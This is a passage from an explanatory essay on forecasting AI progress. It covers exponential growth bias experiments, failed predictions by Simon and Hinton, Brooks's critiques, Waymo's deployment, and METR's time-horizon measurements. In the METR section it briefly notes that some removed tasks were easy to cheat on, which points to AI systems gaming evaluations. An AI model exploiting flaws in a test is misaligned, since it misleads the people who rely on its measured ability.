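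An average can also hide large differences in difficulty. Suppose the model had a 93% chance of solving each of 400 problems, and the other 3,600 were impossible for it. It would solve 372 of the 4,000, as observed. If it then tried the unsolved problems again, it would solve about 26 more. But if every problem had the same 9.3% chance on each attempt, a second attempt would solve about 337 more. The published totals fit both cases. They also come from one model at one time, so they give a success rate per attempt, not per year.

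Still, 372 out of 4,000 is far more informative than a list of successes alone. In August, OpenAI had announced solutions, costing less than $2,000 each, to ten problems whose main result had not advanced for at least a decade. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. The success rate would be 100% if it had tried only those ten problems and 1% if it had tried a thousand.

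*About FrontierMath*, from the AI research group Epoch AI, describes a fixed set of open problems, chosen with the help of mathematicians, so that failures count as well as successes. A related Epoch AI set has 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them open as of August 2026. AI systems have to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget. Because everyone knows the list in advance, nobody can choose the problems after seeing the answers. But because the set is small, a system that could solve 9.3% of such problems in general would typically solve anywhere from four to nine of these 68.

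## Do people underestimate exponential growth or overestimate it?

People do both. When psychologists show them data from a few years of exponential growth and ask what comes next, most answers are far too low. But people also overestimate growth that is already slowing, and investors tend to expect a rising market to keep rising.

### Guessing the next number

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an index with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked them to predict its value five years later. The index grows by a factor of e, about 2.72, each year, so the answer is 22,026. Ninety percent of the participants guessed less than half of that. Researchers now call this tendency exponential growth bias.

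Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, describe the error with a simple model. If a quantity really grows by a factor of e^(b) per year, people extrapolate as if the factor were

α · e^(βb)

Here β is the share of the exponent people take into account, and α reflects a general willingness to give large numbers. In the 1975 experiments, β was about 0.20 for most people who saw a table and 0.04 for those who saw a graph. With α at 1, someone reading the table would expect growth of 22% a year instead of 172% and forecast 403. Someone reading the graph would forecast 181. Adding the last year's increase of 93 five more times gives 613, so such forecasts can be less accurate than extending a straight line.

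The 1975 study is a weak basis for exact figures. *On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) calls it "seriously flawed", although other researchers increasingly cite it. Later experiments with other designs also produced large underestimates, so the general finding doesn't depend on the 1975 study.

One might expect more data to help. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, tested this on 128 psychology students in Leiden, who saw the same growth described by three, five or seven numbers. For a series that rises from 3 to 148 and should go on to about 8,100, the equations they fitted to the answers give these forecasts:

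| Numbers shown | Typical forecast |
|---|---|
| 3 | 780 |
| 5 | 440 |
| 7 | 320 |

This is probably because people judge growth by the differences between neighbouring numbers, which shrink when more numbers cover the same rise. The time span the numbers were supposed to cover made no significant difference. A monthly table of a technology's progress could therefore lead readers to expect less growth than a yearly table of the same progress.

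Inverting the series helped far more. Population growth, for instance, can be shown as a fall in the amount of land per person. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students in Utrecht falling exponential series, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, which reaches 3 after five more years. About a quarter of the students who were asked to predict the final value got it right, and the median student took account of 54 to 65% of the exponent. A falling series has already covered most of its range by the time people see it, and it can't go below zero, so very large errors are harder to make.

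### Loans, savings and a virus

Interest compounds too, so the same bias can cost people money. Suppose a shop offers a $1,000 sofa for twelve monthly payments of $100. The yearly interest rate is about 35%. It looks like 20% because the buyer pays $200 extra, but the buyer owes the full $1,000 only for the first month.

*Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) used American surveys from the 1970s and 1980s that asked people what a loan would cost in total and what interest rate that implied. Households with larger underestimates of the rate borrowed more, saved less and preferred shorter loans and investments. According to the summary in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (Levy and Tasoff, 2015), they also had lower net worth but no more long-term debt relative to income. Stango and Zinman controlled for many other household characteristics,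 but a survey can't rule out that some unmeasured trait causes both the underestimates and the borrowing.

In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected 40 years of retirement savings to grow in a straight line. Someone who saves $100 a month at 5% interest has about $1,230 after a year. Straight-line growth would turn that into about $49,000 after 40 years, but the account will hold about $153,000.

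The coronavirus let psychologists study growth that people had strong reasons to care about. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the number of US cases on each of the past five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. This was partly a test of memory, because anyone who hadn't followed the news and guessed a similar number for every day would also have underestimated the growth.

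In the second study, a short warning that cases were doubling every three days made participants' guesses curve upwards more, though they remained too low. In the third, everyone knew the doubling time and was asked to forecast 15 days ahead. Participants who had to work through the period in three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than those who answered in one go. Both the warning and the three-day steps also increased support for social distancing.

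Earlier researchers had found that going step by step made no difference. But people in their experiments had to work out the growth rate themselves, and they applied the same wrong rate at each step. Lammers and colleagues supplied the rate and made each step one doubling period, so participants only had to keep doubling.

### Trend damping

People also give low forecasts for rising trends that aren't exponential. Lawrence and Makridakis (1989), in *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, asked 350 business students to extend 18 series and found that trends affected their forecasts differently from those of a standard statistical method. People typically forecast values below a rising trend line and above a falling one, whether or not the trend actually slows. Psychologists call this trend damping.

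*Trend Damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013) compares three explanations. People might start from the last data point and not adjust far enough from it. They might pull each forecast towards the average of the trends they have just seen in the experiment. Or they might have learned from experience that growth usually slows, and allow for a slowdown that the data don't yet show.

Their first experiment ran online and collected 793 sets of answers. Participants played advisers to a company. They saw sales for 50 periods and predicted the next eight, on 20 different graphs. Apart from random noise, sales followed the formula

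y = 50 + 300 · (x/50)^k

where x is the period. Sales accelerate if k is above 1 and slow down if k is below 1. Every curve reached 350 in period 50. Eight periods later, the curve with k = 2 has reached 454 and the curve with k = 0.2 only 359.

Across the experiments, people forecast less growth than the formula gave for steep trends, and more for shallow trends and curves that were already flattening. Staying too close to the last data point can't explain both errors, because it would make forecasts too low on every rising curve. The other curves in the experiment did influence people's answers, but both errors also appeared when each participant saw only one series, so that influence can't be the whole explanation. Harvey and Reimers conclude that people already have an idea of how fast things normally grow, and pull their forecasts towards it.

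Trend damping is often sensible. Lawrence and Makridakis wrote that it seems to reflect "a good deal of common sense", and statistical forecasters do it deliberately. A common method multiplies the expected yearly increase by a number φ between 0 and 1 each year:

forecast for year h = current level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) · current yearly increase

If sales are rising by 10 a year and the damping factor φ is 0.9, the forecast for ten years ahead is 59 higher than today instead of 100, and no forecast, however far ahead, is more than 90 higher. Harvey and Reimers cite tests on 1,001 and later 3,003 real series, in which damping the trend improved forecasts at longer horizons. Noisy or erratic series needed more damping, and people do damp noisy series more.

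These tests give only an average, and they compare damping with a straight line rather than an exponential. But for technologies, Farmer and Lafond's undamped cost forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, while the IEA's solar scenarios, which levelled off early, were far too low. So damping, which helps with forecasts of company sales, can do badly on a trend that has many doublings left.

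### When people expect too much

The flattening sales curves are direct evidence of overestimation. If people treat S-curves the same way, they will expect too little while growth is accelerating and too much once it starts to level off. Harvey and Reimers didn't test this, though, since their curves slow down without reaching a ceiling.

People also extend trends that don't exist. *Human judgment*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, uses the example of share prices. These move almost at random, but random movements often produce several rises or falls in a row. If a price is equally likely to rise or fall each month, it has a 77% chance of moving in the same direction for at least four months in a row at some point within 20 months. An investor who sees such a run may take it for a trend and buy.

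Surveys of investors show the same pattern. In 2014, the economists Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer compared six sources of data on American investors' expectations. Investors expected the highest returns after share prices had risen, when standard valuation models predicted low returns. A rise in price makes shares more expensive relative to company profits, so it is a poor reason to expect further rises.

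Wishful thinking may also explain part of the difference between forecasts of share prices and forecasts of coronavirus cases. Harvey (2019), in *Judgment in forecasting*, notes that people's forecasts are too high for things they want and too low for things they don't. Shareholders want prices to rise, while hardly anyone wanted more coronavirus cases.

The same person can both overestimate and underestimate how fast their savings will grow. After a good year, an investor may expect the stock market to return 15% next year, when 5% would be more realistic, and still underestimate how much 5% a year adds up to over 40 years. The first mistake is about the growth rate and the second is about compounding. Someone who forecasts AI progress with a spreadsheet avoids the second mistake but is as likely as anyone else to make the first.

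### Charts, tables and single events

A logarithmic scale should help people judge exponential growth, because it shows that growth as a straight line, and people are good at extending straight lines. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people and found that they extended linear trends precisely and with almost no bias. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people each judged 20 graphs of an epidemic. Their forecasts from logarithmic graphs were near the target. They underestimated most when the scale was linear and the epidemic was well advanced.

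But a logarithmic scale doesn't always help. *The exponential growth bias in graphs* reports that both linear and logarithmic scales can mislead people when they don't suit the context. A reader who easily extends a straight line on a logarithmic scale will just as easily extend it past the point where growth levels off. If a trend is about to slow, the low forecasts people make from a linear graph might do less harm.

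Whether people judge a trend better from a table or a graph depends on the kind of trend. Wagenaar and his colleagues found that people judged exponential growth better from tables. *Bars, lines and points* (Reimers and Harvey, 2022) describes earlier research in which graphs worked better for ordinary trends, because people grossly underestimated those trends in tables. In Reimers and Harvey's own experiments, with more than 4,000 participants, people forecast lower values from bar charts than from the same data drawn as lines or points. One possible reason is that a line suggests a continuous process, while bars look like separate events.

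Experiments with 50 sales figures are only indirect evidence of how people respond to one striking event rather than a process. People who see a single event have no growth rate to underestimate, so they have to supply one. If they take the event as the start of a trend, they may treat its size as normal progress. The experiments can't show how often people do this.

### What laboratory tasks cannot show

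In these experiments, the researchers decide how the series continues. Wagenaar and Timmers asked what value the series would reach "provided that the process goes on uninhibited". Harvey and Reimers scored each forecast against further points from the formula that had generated the series. A participant who expected the growth to slow would therefore score worse, even if that expectation was reasonable.

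Outside the laboratory, nobody promises that growth will continue at the same rate. If the index that rose from 3 to 148 leveled off at 1,000, the forecast of 403 would be too low by a factor of 2.5, and the "correct" answer of 22,026 would be too high by a factor of 22. The coronavirus studies have the same problem. The United States had about 200,000 cases at the end of March 2020. If cases had kept doubling every three days, they would have exceeded the country's population in early May. Schonger and Sele (2021) acknowledge in a footnote to *Intuition and exponential growth* that logistic models may be more appropriate for the long run.

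Even so, at least part of the error comes from the way people process rising numbers. If people forecast too low only because they sensibly expected growth to slow, they should have been just as cautious about the falling series, which describe the same growth, but they did much better on those.

The experiments also test unaided intuition. The Leiden students had 20 seconds per problem, and participants in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* were asked not to use calculators. Professional forecasters have software that compounds a growth rate without error. But these tools don't help someone who misunderstands the problem, and people may not notice that they need help. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, participants strongly overestimated their accuracy, even though they had money at stake.

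Nobody appears to have published a test of how accurately people extrapolate data on AI progress. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be another case where humanity fails to understand exponential growth, but it doesn't test what people expect. It then extends a seven-month doubling time to 2030 and gets AI "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4", though it concedes that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. Readers who extrapolate that trend correctly, without any exponential growth bias, could therefore still expect far too much of AI.

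According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters and experts predicted too little progress on AI tests between 2021 and 2023. That doesn't necessarily mean they underestimated exponential growth, because someone who compounds correctly will still guess too low if the growth rate rises.

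## Why does a sudden advance in AI make people expect more of the same?

Claims that an AI breakthrough is near often start from a single event, such as AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet competition. Since the 1950s, people have made forecasts from such events using several kinds of weak reasoning, and the critics who pointed this out have often made bad forecasts themselves.

### The easy problems come first

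In a 1957 talk Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that machines could already think, learn and create. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) quotes his broader 1965 forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

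Simon had some reason to be confident. Logic Theorist, a program he wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw, had proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. In a review of early forecasts, Open Philanthropy (2016) suggests that some researchers may also have expected to learn fairly soon how human thinking works.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) found the same pattern throughout the field, with a dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulties. His clearest case was machine translation. A researcher had produced a mechanical dictionary by 1954, and over the next ten years five government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research, with little result. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom Dreyfus quotes, explained that early progress had misled researchers.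 They solved many problems in the first year and felt that a working system was close, but those were the simplest problems, and the few that remained were very hard.

Suppose building a translation program requires solving 100 problems, and a team solves 80 of them in the first year. At that pace, the other 20 would take three months. But if each of them takes 100 times as long as each of the first 80 did, they would take 25 years.

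Chess shows how quickly difficulty can grow. A program can choose a move by examining its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its replies to those, and so on. With about 30 legal moves in each position, looking six moves ahead (three by each side) means examining about 729 million sequences, and looking eight ahead means examining 656 billion. A similar search had worked in checkers, which offers far fewer moves, and Arthur Samuel's program had beaten a former Connecticut champion. Dreyfus argued that the apparent difference in degree between such games is in practice a difference in kind.

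He thought the underlying mistake was to treat intelligence as a continuum, with existing programs at the low end and humans further along. He compared AI researchers to a man trying to reach the moon by climbing a tree. The man gets a little closer with every branch, but no tree is tall enough.

Dreyfus then made his own forecast, that "the boundary is near" for digital computers. He believed that they could not tolerate ambiguity as people do, or sense what matters without checking everything. Computers still got better at chess, though slowly. Looking one move further ahead takes 30 times as much computing, or about ten years of progress if computing power doubles every two years, but programmers also found ways to skip most of the moves. A program called MacHack beat Dreyfus, according to The New York Review of Books, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years after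 Simon's deadline. Machines still can't do all human work, but the matrix multiplication proof of November 2026 satisfies Simon's forecast about theorems by almost any standard, 59 years late. Some earlier computer proofs may satisfy it too.

### One task taken for a whole job

People judge one another's abilities from small samples, usually correctly. A stranger who gives a tourist clear directions probably also knows how to pay for the bus. Brooks (2017) warned in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* that this inference fails for machines. Someone who says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a three-month-old baby can play. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the same caption but answer neither question.

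The best-known example came a year earlier, at a 2016 conference in Toronto, where Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. Inside Story quotes a longer version of his remarks, in which he called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected. The argument seemed compelling because deep learning had first become prominent by classifying images.

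Ten years later, the United States had about 10% more radiologists but still had a shortage, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. By 2025, the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had increased its radiology staff by 55%, to 400, as Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

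Hinton conceded in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had meant only image analysis, and he now thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

Better image analysis alone would not have made radiologists obsolete. They also advise other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes carry out procedures. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Demand for scans has also grown, partly because AI made them cheaper and faster to produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that case loads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. One company's software saves radiologists close to an hour per shift by drafting the conclusions of their reports. For an eight-hour shift, that would let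 each radiologist handle about 14% more work, less than the rise in case loads.

This record doesn't prove that radiologists are safe from AI. An ageing population and wider insurance coverage would have raised demand in any case, and the government can change its payment rules. But Hinton's advice was risky even if his forecast about image analysis was only a little early. Radiologists often spend five or six years in specialist training, so a student who took the advice in 2016 might otherwise be working as a radiologist now.

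### A jump taken for a rate

In the same 2017 essay, Brooks accused many people of "exponentialism". They had seen deep learning suddenly improve AI, and expected it to keep improving by the same factor at regular intervals. He argued that Moore's law had a physical basis, because a chip can still distinguish yes from no with half as many electrons, and the halving can be repeated until too few are left. He saw no comparable process in AI research. Deep learning had taken thirty years to develop, and he called its success an isolated event. He thought more such events might follow, but that no law determined how often.

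A jump is especially misleading if people measure the trend right after it. Suppose the score of the best AI system rises by 10% a year for nine years and doubles in the tenth, when somebody has a new idea, and that this cycle repeats. Over ten years the score grows by a factor of

1.1⁹ × 2 ≈ 4.7

which is about 17% a year. Now suppose that forecasters measure recent growth just after a doubling and extend it for ten years.

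| Years of data | Measured growth per year | Forecast for ten years later | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1,024 times higher | 4.7 times higher |
| 3 | 34% | 19 times higher | 4.7 times higher |
| 5 | 24% | 8.6 times higher | 4.7 times higher |
| 10 | 17% | 4.7 times higher | 4.7 times higher |

Forecasts based on short records are biased because people tend to make them in response to a jump. If forecasters chose their starting year at random, three in ten of the three-year records would include a doubling and show 34% annual growth, and the other seven would show 10%. On a logarithmic scale, these average out to the right rate. Someone who made a forecast during the quiet years would expect the score to reach only 2.6 times its starting level in ten years, which is too low.

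A longer record fixes the problem only if jumps keep coming at the old rate. If the new idea makes others easier to find, and a jump now doubles the score every second year on top of its usual growth, the score will be about 52 times higher in ten years. Even the forecaster who measured 34% would have guessed much too low. We can't tell from a single jump whether jumps have become more frequent.

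### Four clocks and the driverless car

Brooks (2026), in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, distinguishes research, hype, deployment and economic change, and argues that people also go wrong by assuming that one of these moves at the speed of another.

| Process | Typical pace, according to Brooks | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 10 to 20 years to a solid laboratory demonstration, sometimes far longer; then major improvements every six months or so | Neural networks, from the first model in 1943 to image labelling in 2012 |
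| Hype | A year or so from obscurity to advertising | "AI agents" on San Francisco buses, from no advertisements in mid-2025 to nearly all AI advertisements in August 2026 |
| Deployment | 20 years or more, even for software | Unix, begun in 1969; Microsoft adopted its free relative Linux in 2012 |
| Economic change | More than 50 years of large-scale use | Electricity in homes, container shipping |

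Someone who sees a major improvement in AI every six months and concludes that most office jobs will be gone in two years is assuming that the economy changes as fast as AI research advances.

Brooks's main example is self-driving cars. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich got a van to drive itself for 20 kilometres on a public motorway at 90 kilometres per hour. In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States with nobody's hands on the wheel or feet on the pedals. In the International Institute for Analytics' *AI Is a Linear, Not Exponential Technology*, Manuela Veloso, who led machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, recalls that when she arrived there in the mid-1980s everyone said autonomous vehicles were just around the corner. She says they still were thirty years later. In 2017 Brooks guessed that real deployment might come four to six decades after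 the Munich drive, between 2027 and 2047.

Paid rides at Waymo, the driverless taxi company that began as a Google project, then rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. They doubled about every 6.6 months. Uber completed about 13.5 billion trips of all kinds in 2025, or 260 million a week, and Waymo would match that in early 2031 if it kept doubling at the same pace.

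It has not kept doubling at that pace. Californians took 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September 2026, about 357,000 a week. This was a state record, but it followed a sluggish summer, and Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In mid-November, news reports still put the national total at more than half a million rides a week, but the earlier doubling time implied well over a million.

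The cars drive fairly well. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, counted 1.28 crashes serious enough for a police report per million Waymo miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The comparison is somewhat tilted in Waymo's favor, because its cars drove mostly on slower city streets. Waymo has also had trouble on faster roads, and took its cars off freeways in May 2026 and again in November. People still do part of the work. Brooks describes remote staff who tell a car which way to turn when its software can't work it out, and gig workers who shut doors that passengers leave open.

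Replacing the existing cars would take a long time even without such problems. If every new car could drive itself starting tomorrow, and owners replaced one car in twenty each year, half the cars on the road would still need a human driver in ten years.

Brooks's durations are rules of thumb from examples he chose, so they can't show that every technology must take as long. A chatbot runs on phones and computers that people already own, and hundreds of millions of people were using one within three years of ChatGPT's release. That is much faster than his twenty years for software, although trying a chatbot is easier than reorganising a company around it. When a reader suggested that the cycles might be getting shorter, Brooks replied that people in all of his examples had also thought their own time was different. That is a reason to doubt that the cycles are getting shorter, but it doesn't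 show that the pace is constant.

### Rewards for bold forecasts

People can make all these mistakes honestly, but money and attention help to spread them. Suppose ten engineers honestly estimate how long a new kind of robot will take, and their answers are 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 years. Investors fund the two with the shortest estimates, and journalists interview those two. The public hears "five to ten years", although the median estimate was 27.5 years.

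Brooks makes a harsher accusation, that promoters use their promises to manipulate capital markets. He cites Hyperloop, a plan to send passengers through low-pressure tubes at very high speed. Every company founded to build it has since shut down. But those failures don't prove that the founders knew they couldn't keep their promises, and Brooks doesn't measure how often promoters make promises they know they can't keep.

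A cautious claim can become exaggerated as it attracts attention. Dreyfus traced what happened after Newell, Shaw and Simon reported in 1958 that their chess program was good in the opening but not yet fully debugged. In 1959 the mathematician Norbert Wiener told a meeting of philosophers that machines could answer a master's moves with textbook replies into the middle game. Another speaker there said that machines already played a good game. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat the program in 35 moves. Dreyfus says the three researchers published nothing about the program's difficulties, and that Simon's next article on chess announced a program for "highly creative" endgames.

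Hinton's forecast also became bolder as others repeated it. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, describes it as a prediction that AI would do everything radiologists do within five years, leaving out the possibility of ten. The site had no reason to exaggerate what AI can do, but a bolder forecast makes a better story when it fails.

Sceptics can benefit from making bold claims in the same way. "The boundary is near" is more memorable than the more accurate "progress will take decades longer than Simon expects". A forecaster's motives, on either side, are a reason to look for better evidence, but they don't show that the forecast is wrong.

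### After the "isolated event"

Deep learning kept producing advances. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can then do many different tasks, followed within a few years. In 2024, companies introduced reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. All of these systems are neural networks trained with backpropagation, the method Hinton's team used to train AlexNet.

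Others besides Brooks expected less. MIT Technology Review stressed in 2017 that deep learning rested on one technique from 1986. In *Deep Learning*, a critique written at the end of that year, the psychologist Gary Marcus quoted a claim that the method had reached diminishing returns in vision and speech. Even if that was true, it was a poor guide to what the method would do with text.

This run of successes should surprise someone who shared Brooks's view. If major advances arrived at random, once every thirty years on average, the chance of three or more in the nine years after his essay would be about 0.4%. At one per decade, it would still be only 6%. This calculation is crude, because people choose after the event which advances count as major, and because the three were not independent. Reasoning models are built from language models, and the proofs came from models of the same family.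 But that dependence also counts against Brooks, because advances that make the next one easier are not isolated. Brooks allows for this in his 2026 essay, where he describes a "gold rush" of improvements once a technology works in the laboratory.

The later successes refute Brooks's description of deep learning, but not his objection to inferring a rate of progress from one jump. In 2012 nobody had the evidence to say whether the next advance would take three years or thirty, so someone who guessed three was lucky. The data available by 2026 are much better because they include many successive systems. His objection remains stronger for machines that do physical work. In *The Myth Buster*, an interview with Newsweek, Brooks points out that a robot for lifting things might become twice as efficient but not three or four times, so its price can't keep falling exponentially.

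Language models also weaken his warning about judging competence from performance. Current systems can easily answer the Frisbee questions. In 2017 Brooks wrote that no program could understand a one-page computer program as well as a student after a month of classes, and AI systems now write far longer programs. An AI system that does one intellectual task well is now much more likely to do a related one well than in 2017, but inferring that it can do a whole job is still risky. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks as saying that we are not on the verge of eliminating coding as a job or of replacing scientists with AI programs. The proofs of 2026 show that AI can do some of the hardest work in mathematics, which is more than many readers of that quote would have expected. But two human computer scientists, not an AI system, noticed that a step in the matrix multiplication proof also answered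 an old question about circuits.

The same systems raise problems for both Simon's and Dreyfus's arguments. They run on digital computers, which Dreyfus thought incapable of such things. But to build them, researchers largely gave up writing explicit rules for thinking and trained networks on examples instead, which was close to starting over rather than improving Logic Theorist. Simon was right that machines would one day do these things, but the success of his program was poor evidence for it.

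These advances are weak evidence about how long deployment takes or whether investors reward bold forecasts. The proofs of 2026 are an especially poor guide to deployment, because a proof is finished once it has been checked, which a computer can do in hours, while a driverless taxi service has to add cars, depots and permits one city at a time.

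## Is measured AI progress exponential, and has it begun to slow?

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to put many successive AI systems on one scale. By this measure, AI progress has been roughly exponential since 2019 and sped up after 2023. In February 2026, three researchers showed that a curve already past its inflection point also fits the data. The next few systems scored far above that curve, but they also solved so many of METR's tasks that the measurements became very imprecise.

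### From human timings to a success curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon. METR gives the same tasks to people and to AI systems. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the result. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task.

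*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that each task typically gets about four human attempts. METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

Each AI system then attempts each task about six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This curve describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, not growth over time:

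ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, a reflects the system's ability, and b is how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles. At a success rate of 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(a/b).

Suppose a system has a horizon of two hours and b is 0.6. The curve then gives these success rates:

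| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

This system's 80% time horizon is 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. METR publishes both figures and finds they have grown at similar rates.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI systems are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the system works for two hours. The system's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being even on each. In METR's tests on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern across 26 systems. If repeated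 attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures, but 83% are.

METR's human completion times are probably longer than someone who knows the work would need. Its contractors see each task for the first time, so METR compares them to new employees or freelancers. An engineer who already knew the code might finish a "two-hour" task in much less than two hours.

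### A doubling time that depends on the tasks

METR first found a doubling time of about seven months for systems released between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026 it published new estimates, having expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised another 53. Many of the tasks it revised or removed had been confusing or easy to cheat on. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

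| Systems released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row barely tests the revision, because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest systems, which it could no longer easily run. The other two rows show how much the choice of tasks matters. On the old tasks, GPT-4's March 2023 version had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, had one of 138 minutes. These two figures alone give a doubling time of 188 days. On the new tasks, the same two systems have horizons of 3.5 and 214 minutes, which gives 148 days.

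Doubling times also get shorter as the starting year gets later, which would suggest faster-than-exponential growth if the measurements were good enough. But the shortest periods contain few systems, and the estimates for the newest systems depend most on the long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more.

Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. If every task took people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would halve, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, estimated how uncertainty in the human times affects both results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised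 them by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

An error that grows with task length would distort the measured doubling time. Suppose METR's times are right for one-minute tasks but twice too long for sixteen-hour ones. Growth from one minute to sixteen hours would then look like 9.9 doublings when it was really 8.9, so the true doubling time would be 11% longer than the measured one. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could cause such an error by making the hard tasks look too short.

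### An inflection point in June 2025

METR had considered a logistic curve for the growth of time horizons and concluded that any inflection point was far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's estimates for 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They estimated that the inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

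The data from 2025 make this understandable. On the old tasks, five leading systems had these horizons:

| System | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 109 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 minutes |

That is a gain of about 13 minutes a month, with no obvious acceleration. A nearly straight stretch like this could be the middle of an S-curve.

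The two sides reached different answers partly because they measured error differently. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues chose the logistic curve that minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. Suppose an early system has a horizon of 1 minute and a late one has a horizon of 200, and compare two curves:

| | Actual | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|---|
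| Early system, minutes | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Late system, minutes | 200 | 200 | 180 |
| Total squared error, in minutes | – | 9 | 400 |
| Total squared error, in doublings | – | 4 | 0.02 |

Curve A is off by a factor of four on the early system, but that is an error of only three minutes. Curve B is off by just 10% on the late system, which is an error of twenty minutes. Curve A therefore has the smaller squared error in minutes, while curve B has the smaller squared error on a logarithmic scale. In METR's data, minimising squared error in minutes makes the fit depend almost entirely on the systems of 2025. Using a logarithmic scale gives GPT-2, whose horizon was measured in seconds, as much weight as GPT-5.

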